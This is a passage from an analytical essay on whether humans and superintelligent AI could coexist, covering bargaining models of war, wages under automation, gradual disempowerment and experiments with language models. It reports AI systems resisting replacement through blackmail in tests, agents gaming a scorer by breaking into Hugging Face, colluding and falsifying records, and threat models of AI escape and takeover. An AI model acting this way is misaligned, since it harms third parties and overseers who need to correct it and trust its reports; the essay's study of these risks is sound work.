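Slower growth can make a bargain possible even if the machines end up just as strong. Suppose the same 200 units arrive in four instalments of 50, and humans' chance of winning a war is 80% at the first, then 60%, 35% and 10%. The machines would gain most from war at the third instalment, when they could expect 45 units (0.65 × 100 − 20). Humans could therefore get up to 155 from peace, more than the 140 they expect from attacking at the start. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon for the general point that bargaining can often work when power shifts gradually.

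But slow growth does not guarantee peace if the stakes are very large compared with the cost of war. If there are eight periods worth 100 units each, and humans' chance of winning falls by ten percentage points a period from 80% to 10%, humans can expect 620 units from an immediate war and at most 570 from peace. This is worrying for a singularity because the future at stake could be enormous.

A war of this kind might begin with humans shutting down the data centres while they still could, which might not look like war at first. States have often acted on similar reasoning. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some historians think that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power. Machines that expected to be shut down might strike first, even from a weak position.

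Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power between humans and AIs. More data and computing power have made AI systems steadily more capable, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. Self-improvement could make the shift faster. Some of the issues the two sides might bargain over would also change the balance of power. Machines that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would lose power if they let machines improve themselves, even within limits. It is hard to find a compromise on either issue that preserves the balance.

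Trade could remove humans' reason to attack. Suppose humans and machines could produce an extra 20 units by trading in the second period, but only if there had been no war. Even if humans' chance of winning had fallen to 10% by then, they could get up to 150 units from peace, so they would no longer do better by attacking. In this example, any gain above 10 units is enough. Salib and Goldstein's proposal can therefore work despite a shift in power, but only if the machines still gain from trading with people after becoming stronger.

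### Whether a war would stay limited

Humans and machines could still coexist after a war if it stopped early enough. Goldstein doubts it would, based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can't negotiate often limit a war by observing some conspicuous line, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, which Schelling called a focal point. Each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same.

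Mutual restraint works best when both sides have similar things to lose. A country that spares its enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own. AIs might have no civilians or cities, and biological weapons wouldn't harm them, so people might have no equivalent restraint to offer in return. Some data centres may also be in or near cities, which would make it hard to attack the machines without killing people.

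Goldstein may overstate the difference. Machines would still depend on particular buildings, power stations and chip factories, and people could offer to spare those. But the two sides would have no history of such understandings and would have to reach one quickly.

### Objections to the models

The most serious objection to applying these models to a singularity is that a superintelligence wouldn't need to bargain with humans, who would be much weaker. Both papers largely concede this. Goldstein compares the situation to people stepping on anthills. Salib and Goldstein write that if AIs could reliably overpower humanity, "We are dead either way", whether or not the AIs have rights. The models therefore mainly cover the period before machines become that strong.

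Salib and Goldstein reply that this period could last longer than it seems. Machines could safely ignore people only if they were almost certain to win a fight, could win with little loss before people destroyed anything valuable, and had nothing to gain from trade. People could make an attack more damaging to machines with a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if machines tried to take over. This might hurt machines much more than people, who do most of their ordinary computing on simpler chips.

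The two-period example supports part of this reply. If humans had no chance of winning the later war, but the machines would still lose 20 units by fighting it, the machines would do better to leave humans anything up to 20 than to fight. The weaker side can demand as much as the stronger side would lose in a war. If that loss fell to 1, humans could demand only 1. A small share of a very large total might still be enough for people to live on, and the machines wouldn't have to care about people to leave it to them. But they would have a strong reason to find and disable whatever made an attack damaging to them.

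Rights might also make machines dangerous sooner, because an AI that owns property can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that AIs too weak to threaten people would stay weak even with some money, and that the strongest would win anyway. For those in between, their model predicts a fight if AIs have no rights, so granting rights could at worst postpone it. But they acknowledge that a postponed fight can be much worse for people. In the two-period example, waiting cuts humans' chance of winning from 80% to 10%. Their answer also relies on the prediction of a fight without rights, which comes from payoffs that nobody has measured.

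Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons, and they would need human oversight to improve their own abilities. They might also have to report how they used computing power. Rights would make these duties easier to enforce, since AIs with money and contracts would have something to lose, but people would have to be strong enough to collect the penalties.

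This proposal is in some tension with the need for trust. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that if AIs tried and failed to take over, legal rights probably wouldn't stop people from uniting against them. This makes granting rights early less risky, but it also gives peaceful AIs reason to worry that they would lose their rights because of what other AIs had done.

A related objection is that neither humanity nor AI is a single player. Salib and Goldstein reply that models of war usually treat a whole country as one player, and that millions of copies of one AI might really act as one if they shared the same goals. Goldstein adds that AIs wouldn't need a government to fight, because many human wars are civil wars between loosely organised groups. He imagines AIs first going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then setting up shared funds, police forces and taxes.

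These replies are more convincing about machines than about people. AI companies compete with one another, as do their home countries, so humans might fail to organise an early attack even if it was in their common interest. In the two-period example, this disunity would prevent a war now, but humans could still be disempowered later, when they could expect no more than 30 of the 100 units, and possibly none.

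### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes better tests of what AIs can do, research into how they reach decisions, and war games that involve AI. These would help if the main danger was that the two sides disagreed about their chances of winning, but they would not be enough if power was shifting, because both sides in the two-period example know the odds and fight anyway. People might even attack sooner if they had a clear forecast of their own decline.

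To make a war easier to limit, he suggests giving AIs bodies, separating civilian AIs from military ones, or setting aside a territory for an AI state, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a list of the retaliation each attack would bring. For example, people might match each human city with a group of data centres that they would destroy if machines attacked the city. The list seems more practical than the Antarctic state, because data centres already exist and people know where many of them are. But people could carry out the threat only if they could still destroy the data centres, and it would do little to deter machines that kept copies elsewhere.

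Another suggestion is to bring AIs into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, since democracies have rarely fought one another. But that record comes from democracies with human voters, who can't copy themselves to gain more votes. In their joint article, Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, and warn that AIs with a right to replicate could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude.

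The remedy that best fits the two-period example is a cap on how fast AI capabilities grow, including limits on AIs improving other AIs. The cap would have to keep humans' later chance of winning at 20% or more. Better measurement would be most useful here, because nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't measure. A strict cap would also delay or prevent a singularity.

People could impose a cap while machines were still weak, so they wouldn't have to rely on the machines' promises. But the cap would still face a commitment problem among humans, because each company or country could gain by growing faster while the rest held back.

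## Whether trade and property would support humans in a machine economy

The peace through trade that Salib and Goldstein propose would last only while people can sell something that machines will buy. They base their hope on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo made the principle famous in 1817.

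### What comparative advantage guarantees

Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. His numbers work just as well if the more productive country consists of machines and the other of people:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| People | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Suppose each side wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the machines need 26 hours to make them and the people need 50. If the machines make 30 extra buns and swap them for 15 of the people's hot dogs, the machines finish in 25 hours and the people in 45.

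Both sides gain from trade because people give up fewer buns than the machines do to make the same number of hot dogs, even though people are slower at making both goods. The machines could have made 22.5 buns in the six hours they take to make 10 hot dogs, while people who make 10 hot dogs give up only 15 buns.

Yudkowsky accepts all this but denies that it would keep people alive. The calculation compares trading with not trading, on the assumption that both sides survive. Suppose a machine can do an hour of somebody's work for 10 cents. No employer will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for the same work, so someone who works 12 hours a day earns at most $1.20. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the worker will starve, even though the job is better than no job and the employer gains too.

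The theorem also assumes that neither side can take what the other has. In the example, trade saves the machines one hour out of 26. If seizing the people's land would save them two hours, they would gain more by seizing it than by trading. Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land they lived on.

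### What happened to working horses

Yudkowsky's other example is the horse. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million in 1900. Railways spread over the same period and created work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. The number peaked at about 26 million during the First World War. Then trucks and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always a wage at which all of Britain's horses could have stayed in work, but it would have been too low to pay for their feed.

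The analogy with horses is a good warning about labour, because machines made horses more useful for sixty years before another machine replaced them. It is a much weaker forecast of what will happen to people. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether they would breed. They could not invest in the machines that replaced them or vote to tax those machines. The United States now has between six and seven million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them. People with property could support themselves after losing their jobs, without depending on anyone's affection, but people with no savings and no political power would be in roughly the horses' position.

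### Wages when machines can do every job

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as AI approaches the ability to do everything people can do. The model divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, as the work of cooks and waiters does in a restaurant, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the whole economy.

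The figures below come from putting illustrative numbers into their equations, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. A machine capacity of 4 means machines could do four times as much work as the entire human workforce.

| Tasks machines can do | Machine capacity | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 30% | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 96% |
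| 55% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 80% or more | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 9 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 100% | 9 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But once machines can do more than 80% of tasks, four units of machine capacity are too few to cover all of those tasks. Some people then work at them too, and everyone's wage drops to what a machine would earn for the same work. If machine capacity grows to nine units, people become scarce again and the wage more than triples. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers lose permanently once machines can do every task, however much capital there is.

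Whether that day comes depends on how complex human tasks can get. If there is no limit, and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider a limit, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, output grows up to about ten times as fast as usual, while wages collapse. Societies could prevent the collapse by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. They could also soften it by automating more slowly and accepting lower output.

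In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Which work stays human in the long run then depends on whether growth requires more of that work. Growth requires more energy, science and logistics, which he calls bottleneck work, but it can continue with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance.

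In the model, machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because if only people did a bottleneck task, the fixed amount they could do would limit everything else. Machines would therefore join in, just as the machines in Yudkowsky's example make some hot dogs as well as buns. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile. Either way, nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers.

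Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and earn more. This case differs from that of the worker who starves on 10 cents an hour, whose wage falls further than the price of food. Suppose a loaf takes an hour of work and some land. If the land is free and an hour of work costs $20, an hour's wage buys one loaf. If machines push the cost of work down to 10 cents, the loaf costs 10 cents too, so an hour's wage still buys one. But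 if machines also use land, and the added demand pushes the rent up to $1 per loaf, the loaf costs $1.10 and the worker needs 11 hours to pay for it.

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete for it. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply, and says wages and rents together would still rise. That would be little help to tenants, because they pay rent and don't receive it. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources such as minerals could make the fall in wages worse. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes this as a possible return to the past, because for most of history land was scarce and labourers were easy to replace.

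The guarantee also uses a low baseline, because Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which computers do no work. Wages could therefore still fall from today's level. In his model, this can happen if new algorithms suddenly make a kind of work automatable when computing power is already plentiful. The table shows the same pattern, with the wage rising to three times its starting level and then falling back to it.

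Models of the next few years are less dramatic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute at Anthropic, sets out three scenarios for 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Yet workers as a group earn almost as much as they would have without AI. If the economy without AI is 100, they receive 45% of 132, or about 59, instead of 60. Electricians and builders do well, partly because the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics. After a singularity, machines would presumably soon be able to do those jobs too.

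### Living from ownership or taxes

If wages shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, land and other capital. These owners would be people, at least as long as AIs could not own property, but most people own very little. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* reports that the richest tenth of American households hold about 90% of shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half hold about 1%. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that people who entered such an economy with few savings might be unable to support themselves.

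Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income, or, as Restrepo suggests, treat computing power as a public resource and share out the returns. Either would take only a small share of output if the economy grew enough. If the economy grew to ten times its present size and the population stayed the same, a tenth of output would give everyone today's average income, and at a hundred times its present size, a hundredth would be enough. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues similarly that compensating workers is a surprisingly modest problem if AI brings growth of 5% to 15% a year, but a very difficult one if labour's share of income falls sharply and growth stays ordinary.

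Tax systems would have to change first. Korinek and Lockwood note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income, which could shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. They assess alternatives such as national investment funds and taxes on computing power.

A machine economy could easily afford to keep people alive. But people would need a lasting claim on its output, and both shares and pensions are only as secure as the government that enforces them. Today, someone who loses all their savings can go back to work. If nobody would pay for human work, a single confiscation or bad investment could ruin them permanently.

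### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubt that governments and markets would keep serving people whose work they no longer needed. Firms now make what people want because people have wages to spend, and consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content. If AI systems did all this work, people might still vote and shop, but they would lose much of their leverage over firms and governments.

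People could lose control without any AI seeking power. Competition would push companies to hand control to machines, as in *The Silent Consensus*, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind. If the state replaced lost wages, people would depend for their income on a government they used to fund. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence, and a worse one, in which machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. They think the second could end in human extinction.

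Their closest real example is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. Qatar and Kuwait support their citizens generously but give them limited political power, which resembles the milder outcome. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is incomplete because all these states still need human officials, soldiers and workers.

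The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that income no longer paid to humans as wages would go to human owners, and that AI systems could invest the money for them. If AIs did earn wages, people could tax them at more than 50%. The author thinks the likely result is extreme inequality, with a few owners and officials in control, rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The author finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few countries and companies could all lose power if they had honest superintelligent advisers, and guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

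Defenders of the argument reply that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, compares people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. These cases support the claim that owners can lose influence, but not that they lose it without noticing. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and James II was deposed in 1688. The aristocrats also stayed comfortable for generations.

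Owners might also willingly give away their wealth and the control that comes with it, in which case being wealthy would not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to produce much of the culture that forms people's opinions. The forum post, which tries to strengthen their case, describes a scenario in which people come to believe that AIs deserve a growing share of the economy for their own purposes.

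In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict, including the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but not the protest movements and changes in public opinion that would slow it. He thinks the expectation of a singularity could itself cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that people would accept disempowerment without resisting. It is less clear that they would win, since strikes work only against employers who need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to suppress.

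The outcome may therefore depend on when people resist. The forum post suggests waiting, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it starts. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for much of the way to full automation and then fall steeply. People would have the most power to demand a lasting share of the machines' output while their work was still valuable, but they would also see the least need for it then.

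## What experiments and incidents with present AI systems show

Peace through trade requires machines that cooperate with people, buy from them and gain by working with them. Researchers can test whether today's language models meet these conditions, although these models are weaker than a superintelligence would be and depend much more on people.

### Language models in repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2) play 1,224 games of ten rounds each against one another. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing.

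GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection by its partner it never cooperated again. If the partner defects in the first of ten rounds and cooperates in the other nine, GPT-4 ends up with 90 points and its partner with 10. If GPT-4 had gone back to cooperating in the second round, it would have had 72 points and its partner 82. By continuing to defect, GPT-4 gains 18 points and its partner loses 72. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

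The researchers also had 195 people play against GPT-4. When the model had to predict the person's move before choosing its own, both sides cooperated slightly more often in the prisoner's dilemma. The same change improved coordination in a second game, where the players did well only if they chose the same option.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% of choices. People cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, although that figure comes from one-round games.

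| Model | Cooperation overall | In the last of ten rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The models were much more alike in strategic reasoning than in cooperation, so skill at the games does not explain why some cooperated more than others. Newer models did not reliably cooperate more. Over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. These results are evidence against both the idea that more capable machines must be hostile and the hope that they will become kind without anyone's effort.

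Gemini 3 Pro's behavior in the last round is the most worrying result for a peace based on trade. The model cooperated more than half the time for nine rounds, then stopped completely when its partner could no longer retaliate. This is why Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on a game with no fixed last round. But only points were at stake in Affonso's study, and the opponents were other models and simple programs, not people. The most advanced models also played only once under each condition.

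### Whether models favour AI-made work

People can trade with machines only if machines choose to buy from them. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and AI versions. The models saw each pair in both orders, because some tend to pick whichever text comes first. Thirteen research assistants also chose between versions, without knowing who had written them.

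| Item | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

If GPT-4 simply wrote better, people should have preferred its texts as often as the models did. But this comparison is weak because only six people judged each kind of item. People and models also preferred the older GPT-3.5's texts about films at nearly the same rate (57% and 56%).

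Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that nobody labelled the texts as human or AI, so the models may have been responding to something other than authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that product descriptions and abstracts are typically written by experts, which makes it less likely that the models were just rejecting careless writing.

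Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of the models' choices and found no clear sign that each model likes its own texts best, as it should if models were loyal to their own lineage. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's appeal to all models and the chooser's general liking for AI text. Chance could easily explain this difference. A preference of 3.4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data, but a weaker one remains possible.

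The models therefore seem to choose AI-written text because they prefer its style, not because an AI wrote it. People who write their own product descriptions would still be at a disadvantage, because models chose the human description of a product over GPT-4's only about one time in nine. Sellers could have a model write their descriptions, but then they would have to pay for access to one.

### Whether people and AI do better together

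Trade can also fail if people have nothing to add to what machines do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

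The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding AI improved performance when people were better (an effect size of 0.46), but adding a person worsened it when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

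These experiments mostly predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and by 26 October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 in the 171 results that allowed the comparison. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but the two analyses agree even though they share almost no studies.

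In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The experiments therefore mainly tested people as supervisors, whereas comparative advantage is about people and AI doing different jobs. They don't show that people have nothing to contribute once AI is better. *AutoAnalysis* found better joint results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments might explain this.

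People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI pairs beat their better member by about 0.3 when participants got this feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, but fell short by about 0.3 when they got an explanation without feedback. The first figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no experiment had directly compared feedback with no feedback.

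A company that sees accuracy fall when a person has the final say will be tempted to remove that person from the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose control in this way. A human check might be worth some lost accuracy if it prevented a disaster, but experiments that score only accuracy, speed or quality can't show whether it would.

### When a model's goal conflicts with instructions

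In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers as agents in fictional companies. Either a plan to replace the model or a conflict between the company's strategy and the goal it had given the model could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had blocked the ethical ways for the model to reach its goal. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. But the results show that a model can act against the people it works for without anyone asking it to.

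According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have not used blackmail in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems, including frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower may go against a model's instructions, but it is not an attack on humanity.

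Anthropic also built a simulation of a cybersecurity incident involving its Mythos 5 model. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. In the 2025 study, by contrast, models behaved better when they stated that they were in a test. Test results are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in reality. A model that does harm only in simulations could also do harm in reality if it mistook a real situation for a simulation.

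### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was the main cause, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

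Three outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They assumed the scorer would check how they had reached their results and wanted to get past that check, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set one up.

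The finding about motives is uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says it marked any important omissions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record, though only on a small scale.

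### Rivalry or the narrow pursuit of a task

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like a group acting together against outsiders. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent became an organiser and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. This makes Goldstein's claim that AIs could organise a fight without a government seem more plausible.

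The narrow pursuit of a task explains the attack better than rivalry between species does. Agents with the same problem had an ordinary reason to help one another, and the motive that METR identified did not involve competing with people. A passing score gives AI systems no land, electricity or security. The agents also didn't all take the same side, as at least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

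This should give little reassurance, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. Bostrom and Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals doesn't require machines to be hostile, only that other people's property be useful for the task. The attack also weakens the idea that machines with bounded goals are safe because they stop when they have finished. An agent with an impossible task never finishes, so even a small goal can lead to more and more drastic attempts. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

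People might bargain with a rival that wanted territory or safety, but they have little to offer an agent that only pursues a score. They would do better to set achievable tasks, monitor agents, and train them to give up or ask for help. These remedies work only if people notice the problem in time, which would be harder with faster or more secretive systems. An agent with the same narrow aim could do far more damage if it controlled a power grid or a laboratory.

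### How far AI still depends on people

Activity on the agents' message board declined after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended then, so people may not have intervened. But the agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned or paid for, and could not continue without those computers.

AI depends on people most for physical things. People run the power stations and grids that supply data centres, and technicians replace the parts that fail. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Customers and investors provide the money. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping people stops benefiting an AI once its ability to repair itself reaches a certain level. AI is probably still well below that level in repairing its hardware.

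AI is closer to independence in software. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute found that models could do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping the copies running. Models have improved a great deal since, so those limits may no longer hold. METR's 11-week review of AI development found that people were still needed for the most important work in training new models. An escaped system might therefore survive for a time on other people's computers, but it would have trouble maintaining them or building better successors.

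An AI system's dependence on people in general does not give any particular person control over it, just as farmers and power station workers do not control the burglars who depend on them. People could shut down a data centre that hosted a dangerous system, but they would first have to find the system and agree to accept the losses from a shutdown. For now, AI's physical dependence on people is a strong reason to doubt that machines could do without humanity, but a much weaker reason to expect machines to obey people.

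### Drawing conclusions about far more capable systems

Experts disagree about how near such systems are. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's AI is "nowhere near" matching general human capabilities, while Tegmark thinks AI is close to outsmarting people. Even if Tegmark is right, evidence about present systems supports only certain kinds of conclusion.

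Evidence from present AI systems is most useful for refuting sweeping claims, since one counterexample is enough. The attack on Hugging Face refutes the claim that AI agents do serious harm only when somebody orders them to, and Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round refutes the claim that a capable AI will always defect once it can do so safely. Neither case shows what most superintelligent machines would do.

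Good results are harder to rely on. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass them all about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks. Even one failure might be too many if the machine were powerful enough to take control. This estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model stays the same. Behavior can change a lot between versions, as the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models shows.

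Good behaviour by a system that depends on people is also ambiguous, because a machine that cared about people would cooperate, but so would one that was waiting until it no longer needed them. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro looked fairly cooperative for nine rounds, and researchers could tell the two apart by watching the last round. People would not want to wait until a superintelligence no longer needed them to find out whether it was trustworthy.

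Knowing why a system behaves as it does would help developers because they could look for the same cause in the next, more capable model, whereas a failure rate applies only to the model they tested. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in an incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Developers could also retrain a model without some of that data. If the behaviour disappeared, they would have found a cause.

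## Proposed forms of coexistence: separation, guardianship and merger

Tests on present systems cannot establish how a superintelligence would treat people, so anyone who proposes a way of living with one has to explain why the arrangement would last. It also matters who would hold power and what people would give up.

Tegmark compiled an early catalogue of possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises all twelve. In four of them nobody builds a superintelligence, and in two more machines replace people. The other six have people living alongside one:

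| Scenario | Who holds power | What keeps it in place | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Owners, both human and machine | Property rights | Any say over what machines do with their share |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI | The AI's goals | Self-government |
| Protector god | One AI that hides | The AI's goals | Real control, though they still feel in control |
| Zookeeper | One AI | The AI's wish to keep some humans | Their freedom |
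| Gatekeeper | People, within a limit the AI sets | The AI's power to block rivals | Further technological progress |
| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | Confinement | Possibly a lot, if the controllers are bad |

Innovation Vista's summary of the book divides peaceful coexistence into cases where the AI is forced into it and cases where the AI wants it. It puts the libertarian utopia in the second group, although that scenario is supposed to rest on property rights. This seems correct, because property rights would protect people only if the machines chose to respect those rights or somebody could make them.

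### Separation and who guards the border

Tegmark's libertarian utopia divides the land into machine zones, human zones and mixed zones. Humans and machines could then disagree about almost everything, as long as both respected the borders.

Borders between very unequal societies have often depended on the stronger side. India forbids anyone to go within about nine kilometres of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a small group of hunter-gatherers rejects contact with outsiders. The islanders killed an American missionary who landed in 2018, but they could not stop a navy with arrows. They keep their island because India has decided to leave them alone and would gain very little by taking it.

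In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Sioux a territory that included the Black Hills of Dakota. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and by 1877 the government had taken the hills because they had become more valuable. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Machines that kept inventing new uses for minerals and land might find many similar reasons to cross a border with humans, unless most of their industry had moved into space.

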